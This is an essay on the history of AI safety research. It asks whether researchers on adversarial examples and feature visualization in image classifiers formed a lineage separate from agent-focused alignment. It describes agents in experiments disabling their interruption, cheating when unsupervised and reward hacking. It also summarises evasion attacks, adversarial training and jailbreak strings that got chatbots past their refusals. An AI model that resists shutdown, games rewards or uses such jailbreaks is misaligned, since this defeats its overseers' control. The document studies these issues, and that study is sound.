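# Did researchers on image-classifier interpretability and robustness form a separate lineage from agent-focused alignment?

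## The claim about agent framings and the tests for a separate lineage

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with people's values or intentions. The field was theoretical for much of its early history, and its writers usually pictured an advanced AI as an agent, a system that has goals, takes actions to further them and observes the results. Many pictured a utility maximizer, an idealized agent that picks the action with the highest expected value under a fixed set of preferences. When alignment researchers began experimenting on neural networks, they often worked with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns to choose actions that earn reward.

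Some critics believe that agent framings steered what the core alignment community studied before 2020, and that this explains why its first neural-network experiments used RL agents. An agent framing treats AI risk chiefly as a problem of agents that pursue goals. Agent-focused alignment is research that starts from such a framing, whether through theory or experiments on RL agents. The core alignment community consists of the people whose main stated aim in those years was to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, though people disagree about who belongs to it.

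The claim is causal, and showing that the theory came before the RL experiments isn't enough to establish it. In the mid-2010s, RL systems reached human-level play in Atari games and beat a world champion at Go, so a researcher could have taken up RL because of those successes without having read about utility maximizers.

In the same years, other researchers were studying image classifiers, which are not agents, and asking questions that sound like safety questions. Some worked on interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally. Others worked on robustness, which is how well a model keeps working on inputs that are unusual, shifted or chosen to make it fail. An independent objection to the claim is that if safety researchers were already doing this work, agent framings can't have influenced the field as much as the critics allege.

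The strength of the objection depends on whether these people belonged to the same community as the agent theorists or formed a separate lineage. A separate lineage here means a line of researchers with their own teachers, texts, problems and collaborators.

### How a classifier differs from an agent

An image classifier is a model, here a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. It takes a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each label in a fixed list, perhaps 0.92 for "cat" and 0.05 for "fox". During training, an algorithm compares these scores with the labels that people have attached to a large collection of pictures and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the errors. After training, the network is ordinarily a fixed mapping from pictures to scores, and it does nothing further once it has produced the scores.

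According to *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, networks trained to classify images develop internal representations of edges, shapes and objects, and researchers had done less work on the representations inside RL systems. Feature visualization is one way to find such representations. It involves making images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network, to see what that part responds to. Robustness research studies the errors networks make. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use, such as a change from summer to winter photographs. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong.

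At each step, an agent receives an observation and takes an action, which partly determines the next observation. RL researchers usually describe this loop as a Markov decision process, which has four main parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. The standard objective is to maximize total reward over the whole run, so an action can be worth taking because of what it makes possible much later.

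Formally, a classifier is a special case of reinforcement learning (RL) in which the picture is the state, the label is the action, the right label earns a reward of 1, and the run ends after one step. Someone might prefer RL for this reason, since results about the general case ought to cover the special one. But the one-step case leaves out most of what worried alignment writers, because a system with no later steps has no opportunity to disable its off switch or tamper with the source of its reward. It can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, and it is still difficult to know what goes on inside the network. So researchers had grounds for thinking classifiers irrelevant if they thought the danger lay in the pursuit of goals, but not if they thought it lay in unreliable or opaque networks.

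### The agent tradition

The mathematical core of the tradition is expected utility. Write P(o | a) for the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) for how much the agent values that outcome. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

with the sum running over all possible outcomes, and a utility maximizer takes whichever action has the highest total. A 10% chance of something worth 100 beats a certainty of something worth 9.

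Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe how the picture of AI as a rational agent entered writing on AI risk. In their account, this writing moved in the 2000s from futurist speculation towards arguments from decision theory, mirroring a trend in AI research at large. Alignment writers took a model that was already standard in AI and asked what would happen if somebody built a very capable rational agent.

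In his influential paper "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro proposed that a system with almost any goal will tend to preserve itself, improve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goal, because each of these helps it achieve that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he combined it with much of the other thinking about highly capable AI.

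One of Bostrom's examples, which Burden et al. retell, shows how directly the argument depends on the formula. Suppose a system's task is to make one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, and another count always raises the probability of success slightly. If nothing else has value to the system, that slight increase is reason enough to turn ever more of the planet into counting equipment. The example is much weaker without the maximizing, since a system that only had to be almost certain it had made a million would stop.

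The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, turned this style of thought into a research programme. Its agent foundations agenda, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out in 2014, called for mathematical research on idealized agents (MIRI added a second agenda, on machine learning, in 2016). A good example of the approach is the shutdown problem, which asks how much utility an agent should attach to someone pressing its off switch. If the value is too low, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch, and if it is too high, the agent has a reason to make them press it. Burden et al. explain that making the agent indifferent also fails, because it then has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. The problem does not depend on neural networks or any other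 particular way of building the agent.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, approached similar worries from within academic AI. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which he wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), defines value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, determined by the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward function from behaviour, but it assumes that the person being watched is simply doing the task as well as possible. The paper proves that this is not always the best thing for the person to do.

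In their example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1 that the robot can't see, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. Acting alone, the person should make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the robot starts with no idea about θ and assumes the person chose as if acting alone, it will estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign of near indifference, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2, so optimal play includes teaching the robot. Russell's group still modeled the robot as a utility maximizer, but changed what it knows about its own utility function.

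People sympathetic to alignment have since questioned how much of this the field needed. *Reinforcement learning does not select for reward maximising agents in general*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses doubt that training by reward produces systems that maximize a simple utility function, and points out that humans pursue goals without being expected-utility maximizers. The post still treats AI as an existential threat, for reasons that require only goal-directed systems and selection for power-seeking. This suggests two versions of the claim about steering. The stronger is that the idea of a utility maximizer in particular shaped the experiments. The weaker, which seems much easier to defend, is that a general picture of goal-pursuing agents did.

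### The first experiments on RL agents

Three papers from 2017 illustrate what agent-focused researchers did once they had neural networks to work with. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots using only people's choices between pairs of short video clips. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an Atari-playing agent for four hours to block any catastrophic actions, and trained a second model to imitate the person's decisions. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues built a suite of environments, none larger than ten cells by ten, that pose eight safety problems to an RL agent.

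The preference method runs three processes at once. An agent acts and produces recordings of its behaviour. A person sees two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher totals to the clips that people prefer, and the agent trains on those predicted rewards. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted totals for two clips, the model puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

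exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

so totals of 2 and 1 give about a 73% chance. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback sufficed for most of the tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach behaviours, such as a backflip, for which nobody had an obvious reward function to write down.

Christiano and colleagues gave two motives for "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". The first was practical: RL had succeeded mainly on tasks with a clear reward function, which tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg lack. They then linked the difficulty of specifying rewards to concerns about misaligned AI, citing Bostrom and Russell. It's hard to say which motive mattered more, and the paper's first paragraph lends support to explaining it by the excitement over deep RL alone.

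*AI Safety Gridworlds* is stronger evidence for the claim. Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, chose its problems with very powerful artificial agents in mind and took several from the theoretical literature. In one environment, which represents the shutdown problem, the agent's path to a goal runs through a cell that has a 50% chance of halting it permanently, and a button elsewhere disables the interruption. In another, the agent loses 30 points for stepping on a certain tile, but only when a supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues developed this second environment with people at MIRI and compared it with Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it no longer has to.

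Each environment has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a performance function, which it doesn't observe and which captures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues called a problem one of specification if the two functions differ, and one of robustness if they coincide but the agent still struggles. They trained two recent RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. Both took the forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was absent. In a gardening task, both collected reward by putting a bucket over the agent's head, which made every tomato plant look watered. As earlier theory had predicted, A2C learned to press the button that disables interruption and Rainbow didn't.

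None of the specification failures was surprising, because neither algorithm had a way to handle an incorrect reward function. The experiments are better read as showing that researchers can pose these problems to real learning systems than as a discovery about those systems.

The robustness half of the suite is closer to what classifier researchers were doing. One environment tests distribution shift by moving a lake of lava up or down by one cell after training. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, but on the altered map Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5, sometimes because the agent ran straight into the lava. Another environment tests whether an agent can cope with a hostile opponent, and the paper cites the literature on adversarial examples when discussing it.

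They also concluded that specification problems should probably have higher priority than robustness. An agent that gets better at handling surprises will collect more reward, they reasoned, so training already pushes towards robustness, but nothing similar pushes an agent to repair a faulty reward function. The argument depends on thinking about reward-seeking agents, and it shows how an agent framing could direct attention away from robustness without anyone dismissing the subject.

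Leike and colleagues left out interpretability for a different reason. They found it hard to turn into a gridworld, but stressed that they did not consider it unimportant. They also said that interpretability had yet to be developed for deep RL. Here the choice of RL environments alone seems to have narrowed the list of topics.

Similar work continued through the end of the decade. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined the clip comparisons with recordings of expert play. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a research programme around learned reward functions and called its target "the agent alignment problem". In Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, simulated robots must travel to a goal while avoiding unsafe areas. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists Safety Gym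 beside the gridworlds as a standard benchmark. The gridworlds are still in use, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that places language models in text versions of them.

Still, these papers are not independent evidence about a whole community, because Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg co-wrote the preference paper, the gridworlds paper and the 2018 research programme. A few people with a shared interest could have produced much of the pattern.

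The experiments in training safer agents also relied on ordinary supervised networks. The reward predictor in the preference method learns from labelled comparisons, much as a classifier learns from labelled pictures. The model that imitates the human overseer in *Trial without Error* also learns from labels.

### Six tests of a separate lineage

Whether the classifier researchers formed a separate lineage is partly a question of degree, and one fact about one person won't settle it. Six kinds of evidence are relevant.

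| Test | Where to look | Result that would indicate separation |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Degrees, supervisors, first research jobs | They learned from teachers in fields such as computer vision, computer security or learning theory, with no early contact with agent-focused researchers |
| Stated motive | Introductions to papers, interviews, personal accounts | They wanted secure products, reliable predictions or scientific understanding, and did not mention catastrophe from advanced AI |
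| Works cited | Reference lists | They cited neither Omohundro, Bostrom and MIRI nor the papers that built on them |
| Co-authors and employers | Author lists, affiliations, acknowledgements | They rarely wrote with agent-focused researchers or worked on the same teams |
| Funding | Grant records, acknowledgements | Companies and ordinary science agencies paid for the work, and donors concerned about advanced AI did not |
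| Use by agent-focused researchers | Methods and arguments in agent-focused papers | Agent-focused researchers did not build on the classifier results |

*AI Safety Gridworlds* states a concern with very powerful agents, cites Omohundro, Bostrom and MIRI's agenda, and thanks Bostrom for his feedback. A paper that did the same would be poor evidence of a separate lineage, even if it were about classifiers.

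All six tests can mislead. Training is probably the least discriminating, because nearly everyone who ran experiments on neural networks came through a computer science department or a similar one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* was written entirely within Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science. We therefore learn little from a degree from such a place unless we also know who the supervisor was and what the student read. Motives are hard to infer from conference papers, since an author who worries about human extinction may write only about error rates to satisfy reviewers. A shared employer means less at a company with thousands of researchers than at an institute with ten.

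The direction and timing of a connection also matter. "AI Safety Gridworlds" cites work on adversarial examples, which shows that agent-focused researchers had noticed that work, but it doesn't show that the people who discovered adversarial examples had read Bostrom. A grant that arrives three years into a research programme is evidence of a funder's interest, but little evidence of where the programme came from. Researchers' training, early motives and early citations are therefore better evidence of origins than later grants or later use of the work.

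An invented case shows how the tests can give conflicting results. Ana and Ben work in a university laboratory, where they study why classifiers misread road signs covered in snow. Both trained in computer vision, a carmaker pays for their work, and their papers cite only other vision papers. They want to prevent crashes. In the next office, Chloe and Dev write papers on the same road signs, with the same supervisor and much the same reference lists, but they chose the topic after reading *Superintelligence*, and a foundation that worries about advanced AI pays their salaries. Both pairs look separate from agent-focused alignment on training and works cited, but only Ana and Ben look separate on motive and funding. If an agent-focused team then borrowed Ana and Ben's snowy pictures to test a robot, Ana and Ben would fail the sixth test of separation, even though neither their work nor their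 motives had changed. Anyone who used that test alone would place them in the wrong tradition.

Even clear evidence that the classifier researchers formed a separate lineage would not settle the original claim. A defender could say that their work is no evidence of what guided the core community, or even that outsiders had to do it because the core community was focused on agents. A critic could answer that research on neural network safety was flourishing without any agent framing, and that the claim mistakes one group for the whole field.

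## Adversarial examples and the security and learning-theory researchers who studied them

Two groups of researchers began studying adversarial examples separately. By 2004, data-mining and security researchers were studying how spammers get past filters. In 2013, deep-learning researchers who cited none of that work found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. Neither group started out of concern about advanced AI, and even these two groups took years to build on each other's work.

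### Spam filters and malicious files

Many spam filters of the early 2000s added up evidence from the words in an email. Spammers responded by adding innocent words, people rebuilt the filters by hand, and the spammers adapted again. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. They were computer scientists at the University of Washington writing for a data-mining conference, and they saw the same contest in fraud detection, intrusion detection and counter-terrorism.

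In Dalvi and colleagues' model, each word has a score, which is higher the more typical the word is of spam, and the filter blocks an email if the total is above a threshold. Suppose an email scores 5, the threshold is 2, and each innocent word the spammer adds lowers the score by 1. Three words will get the email through. Irrelevant words make an email sell less, so the spammer will add them only if delivery is worth more than they cost. A filter built with this information can calculate which innocent-looking emails probably started as spam. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a collection with 481 spam emails. An ordinary filter missed 94 of them, and it missed all 481 once a simulated spammer began adding words. The filter designed to account for the spammer's changes missed 93.

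The two players in Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer and a filter, both maximize expected utility, the formula at the centre of the agent tradition. Dalvi and colleagues took the formula from game theory and from research on classifiers for which some mistakes are worse than others. It is so common that its presence in a paper is almost no evidence of lineage. The absence of AI-risk texts from their reference list shows that the study of evasion started without those ideas, but it can't show that they rejected them, because they wrote four years before Omohundro's paper and ten before *Superintelligence*.

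The following year Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers don't have perfect knowledge of the filter. They worked out how an attacker could learn enough about a simple filter to get past it.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended evasion to more complicated classifiers, including neural networks. Its main test was detecting malicious PDF files. The attacker repeatedly makes whichever small change to the file lowers the classifier's "malicious" score fastest, while staying within a set distance of the original. Deleting parts of a PDF tends to break it, so Biggio and colleagues allowed the attacker only to add things. Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. An attacker who couldn't see inside the classifier did nearly as well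 by training a copy on 100 files.

The neural networks seemed much harder to fool, partly because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, which left the attacker no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues also pulled each file towards known innocent files, the attack worked again. Researchers later made the same mistake with image classifiers, calling a defence robust when the attack had only got stuck.

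### Imperceptible changes to pictures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues came from deep learning rather than security, and worked at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported two things that had surprised them about image-recognition networks.

Szegedy and colleagues reported a result about interpretability and a better-known one about robustness. Earlier researchers had tried to work out what a single unit in a network meant by collecting the pictures that activated it most. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units picked out sets of pictures that looked just as coherent, which suggested that single units were not special. For the robustness result, they searched for the smallest change r that would make a network give the picture x + r a chosen wrong label. They found changes that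 were hard to see in every network they studied. In one set of examples, a well-known network labeled every altered picture an ostrich.

Random noise does far less damage than targeted changes. When researchers added so much noise to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that people could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got 51% right. A targeted change about one-sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. The targeted changes also carried over somewhat to other networks. Adversarial examples made for one network gave another, trained on entirely different images, an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers made the targeted changes roughly two-thirds larger, the second network's error rate was 43%.

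They presented this as a puzzle about generalization, asking how a network could do so well on new pictures and fail on near-copies of them. They did not mention attackers, and none of their 13 references is about security or AI risk.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, all at Google, argued that deep networks fail on adversarial examples because they are too linear. Many people had supposed that nonlinearity was the cause.

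Consider a linear classifier that tells 7s from 3s. It multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, and a positive score means "7". If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the best plan is to lower every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and raise every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

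An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.25. The attacker can then move the score by 0.25 × 784 × 0.05 = 9.8 (ignoring pixels that are already pure black or white). An image of a 7 that originally scored 3, or about 95% confidence, would then score −6.8, or about 0.1% confidence. If the attacker instead moved each pixel by 0.25 in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by only 0.35. The targeted change grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but the random one grows only with the square root of that number.

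In their own experiment with 3s and 7s, a linear classifier's error rate went from 1.6% to 99% at this value of ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed treating a deep network as if it were linear near each picture. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising each pixel slightly would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the error. This takes one calculation, whereas Szegedy's method needed a slow search. On MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they trained the same kind of network on both ordinary and altered digits, its error rate on new altered digits fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead barely helped.

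The speed mattered to them because they wanted to train on adversarial examples, and they were pleased that this training also reduced errors on ordinary digits. They drew one conclusion that an alignment researcher might have drawn, that a model can label its test data correctly without understanding the task. But they were thinking about object recognition and cited no AI-risk or security texts in support.

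### Robust training as a worst-case problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the field its standard formula. They worked at MIT and borrowed from robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that they traced to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how wrong the network is about a picture x with the correct label y. Robust training looks for weights that solve

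min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by at most ε, which keeps the altered picture within what mathematicians call an ε-ball around the original. The inner part of the formula finds the worst change in S, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make that change harmless.

For the 7 in the earlier example, ordinary training with the usual logistic loss uses the original score of 3, which gives a loss of about 0.05 and leaves little to improve. Robust training uses the worst-case score of −6.8, which gives a loss of about 6.8, so shrinking the weights that the attacker is exploiting would reduce the loss substantially.

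One can write down the worst case exactly for a linear model, as above, but not for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues therefore approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves the picture back into the ball whenever it leaves. To check whether this missed much worse changes, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and kept ending up with similar losses. This is good evidence that the method gets close to the worst case, but it isn't proof, as they acknowledged.

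On MNIST, with ε at 0.3, their network got 98.8% of ordinary digits right and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried with full access to the network. The results were much weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, where the network got 45.8% right under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was also lower, at 87.3% compared with 95.2% for ordinary training.

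Four of the six tests of separation bear directly on these papers.

| Paper | Field and employers | Stated motive | AI-risk texts cited | Outside funding named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Data mining; University of Washington | Filters that keep up with spammers and fraudsters | None | Sloan Fellowship |
| Biggio and colleagues | Security and pattern recognition; Cagliari, Potsdam, Tübingen | Testing the security of malware detectors | None | Sardinian regional government, Humboldt Foundation |
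| Szegedy and colleagues | Deep learning; Google, Facebook, New York, Montreal | Explaining surprising behaviour | None | None |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Deep learning; Google | Explaining the errors and training better models | None | None |
| Mądry and colleagues | Optimization and learning theory; MIT | Secure cars, face recognition and malware detection | None | US National Science Foundation, Google, Sloan |

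The last row is probably the most informative, because by 2017 an author could easily have cited *Superintelligence* or MIRI. But Mądry and colleagues didn't need Bostrom's work to prove anything about an ε-ball, so the table is better evidence of where the methods came from than of what the researchers privately worried about.

Research on adversarial examples also had two lineages. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of a decade of security research, Biggio and Fabio Roli defined evasion as manipulating inputs to get past a trained classifier. This definition covers both spam written to get past a filter and the images Szegedy altered so that a network labelled them ostriches. Yet Biggio and Roli found that most of the new research on defending image classifiers had developed without close connections to the older security work. Since the two groups had largely failed to build on each other's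 work despite sharing a problem and much of the mathematics, it would be unsurprising if both had also missed MIRI's work.

### Bugs or features

By 2019 researchers could easily produce adversarial examples but still disagreed about what they were. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), Mądry's group proposed an explanation based on two kinds of useful pattern in pictures. Robust features, such as the shape of an ear, remain useful when an attacker makes small changes. Non-robust features also help to predict the label, but people can't see them and an attacker can easily reverse them. A network trained only for accuracy will use both kinds.

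To test this, their main experiment took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They built a whole training set of such pictures, which would look mislabelled to a person, and trained a new network on it. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful. On CIFAR-10 it got about 63% right, compared with about 95% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. It still got about 44% right in a harder version, where they always replaced the true class with the next one on the list so that anything the network learned from visible shapes would lead it to the wrong answer.

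They also ran the reverse experiment and removed from the training pictures whatever a robust network ignored. Ordinary training on what remained produced a fairly robust network. They concluded that the vulnerability comes from the data as much as from the network. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks trained on similar pictures will learn the same invisible patterns.

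Other researchers accepted the experiment more readily than the claim in the paper's title. Preetum Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples are just bugs that might result from limited data, overfitting or wrong labels. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), Ilyas answered that only non-robust features could have carried over to the new network, which left the original argument intact. His answer seems right to me, but it supports only the claim that some adversarial examples involve useful features, and Nakkiran's point was that others don't.

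*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later challenged the usefulness of non-robust features by testing whether a network could learn good general representations from them alone, as it can from ordinary pictures. The features worked for supervised classification but poorly for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without labels, and poorly when transferred to new tasks. There is also a philosophical dispute about whether such patterns should be called errors. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the possibility that they might be real regularities in the world that we miss only because our eyes or minds are too limited.

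Ilyas and colleagues described the underlying problem as a "misalignment" between the human idea of robustness and the geometry of the data. An alignment researcher would find this familiar, since the network does exactly what its training rewarded and not what people intended. But Ilyas and colleagues reached this view through experiments on images, and their argument doesn't require a system that pursues goals.

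### Whether small perturbations matched real attacks

Researchers in the field soon challenged the security motive in these papers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed the same setup, in which the attacker receives a random picture, may change it only within an ε-ball, and succeeds if the classifier gets it wrong. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed picture to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

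In perhaps researchers' favourite example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern and stick it on the sign. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down would be much easier, and it works in any weather and requires no knowledge of machine learning. People who illegally stream boxing matches already evade copyright detectors by cropping the video or filming a television screen, and their viewers don't mind that the changes are obvious. An attacker can also change nothing and wait for the classifier to make a natural mistake. Many defences made such mistakes more likely by increasing the error rate on ordinary pictures.

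Gilmer and colleagues tried deliberately obvious attacks on the MNIST network from Mądry's group, which nobody had yet broken under the standard rules. When they altered the background around each digit and left the digit itself readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts. These changes were far larger than those the defence was designed to resist, so it hadn't failed at its stated task, but the network still didn't recognize digits the way people do.

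The usual reply is that small perturbations are a clean test case. If a picture has barely changed, everyone agrees that its label shouldn't change either, so a researcher can score a defence automatically. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, added a similar note of dissent. He thought that work on small perturbations could be useful basic research if it revealed something fundamental about deep networks, and that it might later help with security. According to the critique, the 2014 work on the fast gradient sign method had treated small perturbations as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would generalize.

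I think this is a good justification for the early papers but a weaker one for the dozens that followed. By 2018 the best methods succeeded by training directly against the test, and they seemed not to generalize to other kinds of attack. Defences were also harder to evaluate than researchers had hoped. Nicholas Carlini and others had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than reported. Several Google researchers responded to these problems with a contest that didn't require perturbations to be small, and Catherine Olsson discussed the question of motives in a 2019 essay.

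The dispute also affects how much weight to put on stated motives. Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers mentioned security in their introductions but hardly analysed any real threat. If they were right, the security motive was often a convention, and a paper that opens with self-driving cars is weak evidence that its authors were mainly concerned about cars. Some researchers may have wanted a well-defined problem with a number to improve, and a few may have been thinking about advanced AI. Gilmer and colleagues also treated adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once someone optimizes for it. Alignment writers apply the same idea to agents that exploit a faulty reward function, such as the agent in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that put a bucket over its head.

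### What the researchers said about AI safety

The clearest early statement is *Attacking Machine Learning with Adversarial Examples*, a February 2017 OpenAI blog post by Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. They called adversarial examples a concrete AI safety problem that researchers could address in the short term, and said fixing them was hard enough to require serious effort. They also reported that the same kind of attack works on RL agents, and noted that even simple algorithms can behave very differently from how their designers intend.

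This counts against a complete separation. A founder of the deep-learning side of the field worked at a laboratory with a declared interest in advanced AI and presented his subject as part of AI safety. But the post came more than three years after the discovery, and its main example of harm was a car misreading a stop sign. "AI safety" could already mean anything from preventing crashes to preventing human extinction, and the post doesn't commit its authors to the second meaning. I read it as evidence that the two groups had met by 2017, but not that concern about catastrophe had led anyone to discover adversarial examples.

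Carlini, Goodfellow, Papernot, Mądry and others wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences. It gives three reasons to study the subject: to defend against attackers, to test how systems behave in the worst case, and to measure progress towards human-level abilities. The second reason would also matter to someone worried about advanced AI, because a single failure of a very capable system might be disastrous. But that argument isn't central to the guide, and worst-case testing matters just as much for aircraft software.

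### Later moves to AI laboratories

Several of these people now have prominent roles in AI safety. Mądry took leave from MIT in 2023 to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models. He moved to other research at OpenAI the next year. Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon who had worked on defences with mathematical guarantees, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and chairs its safety and security committee.

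I don't think the dates when these researchers took the jobs show that they had previously been outsiders. Anthropic did not exist before 2021, and OpenAI set up the Preparedness team only in 2023, so nobody could have taken these jobs at the time of the image-classifier papers. Nor does accepting such a job show that someone had cared about the risks all along. Some researchers moved earlier, including Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, who both worked on the 2013 paper with Szegedy and helped found OpenAI in 2015. I would be equally cautious about inferring researchers' earlier views from later grants by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about advanced AI.

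A change of subject explains at least part of the movement. Once companies trained language models to refuse dangerous requests, getting past the refusals became the kind of evasion problem that security researchers already studied. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), a group that included Carlini and Kolter, showed that they could compute apparently meaningless strings of text that made chatbots comply. They searched for the strings using open models and found that many also worked on commercial ones, much as Szegedy's pictures had fooled networks other than the one he made them for. Carlini and Kolter could now work on alignment without changing their methods much.

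The difficulties of earlier robustness research also carried over to language models. Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that a decade of work on robustness made little measurable progress because researchers kept proposing defences that later tests broke. They fear that research on language models is repeating the pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second*, written later that year by a group including Carlini, gives them some support. It reports that attacks tailored to each of 12 recent defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

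The causes of adversarial examples are also still in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) draws on interpretability research to propose that they arise because networks store more features than they have units, which makes the features interfere with one another. Its reference list includes both Goodfellow's 2014 paper and a 2024 paper on interpreting language models that Jan Leike, lead author on *AI Safety Gridworlds*, co-wrote. The reference lists from 2013 to 2017 contain no such mix.

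Mądry trained in the theory of algorithms, and Carlini wrote his doctorate in computer security at Berkeley under David Wagner. Kolter wrote his doctorate at Stanford on learning and control for robots, which is close to RL. He had the background to run experiments on agents but spent the late 2010s on classifiers, so familiarity with RL did not by itself lead people to study safety through agents.

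## Feature visualization and the group around the journal Distill

While robustness researchers studied when image classifiers fail, another group studied how they succeed, by trying to find out what each part of a trained network responds to. The group's best-known member is Chris Olah, who worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team at the time, and at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2019 Olah told alignment researchers that the ideas they found new in his work came from a separate community. This is the most direct testimony for a separate lineage. But before he took up neural networks, Olah already knew people who later became prominent in AI safety.

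### Making pictures that activate a unit

A neural network consists of many small units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result, called its activation. Anyone who has the network can read the weights, but they mean little to someone who doesn't know what the units represent. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization from the effective altruism movement, Chris Olah pointed out that researchers often inspected the weights of the first layer but almost never those of later ones (*Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*). They knew what the inputs were only for the first layer, which receives the red, green and blue values of the pixels.

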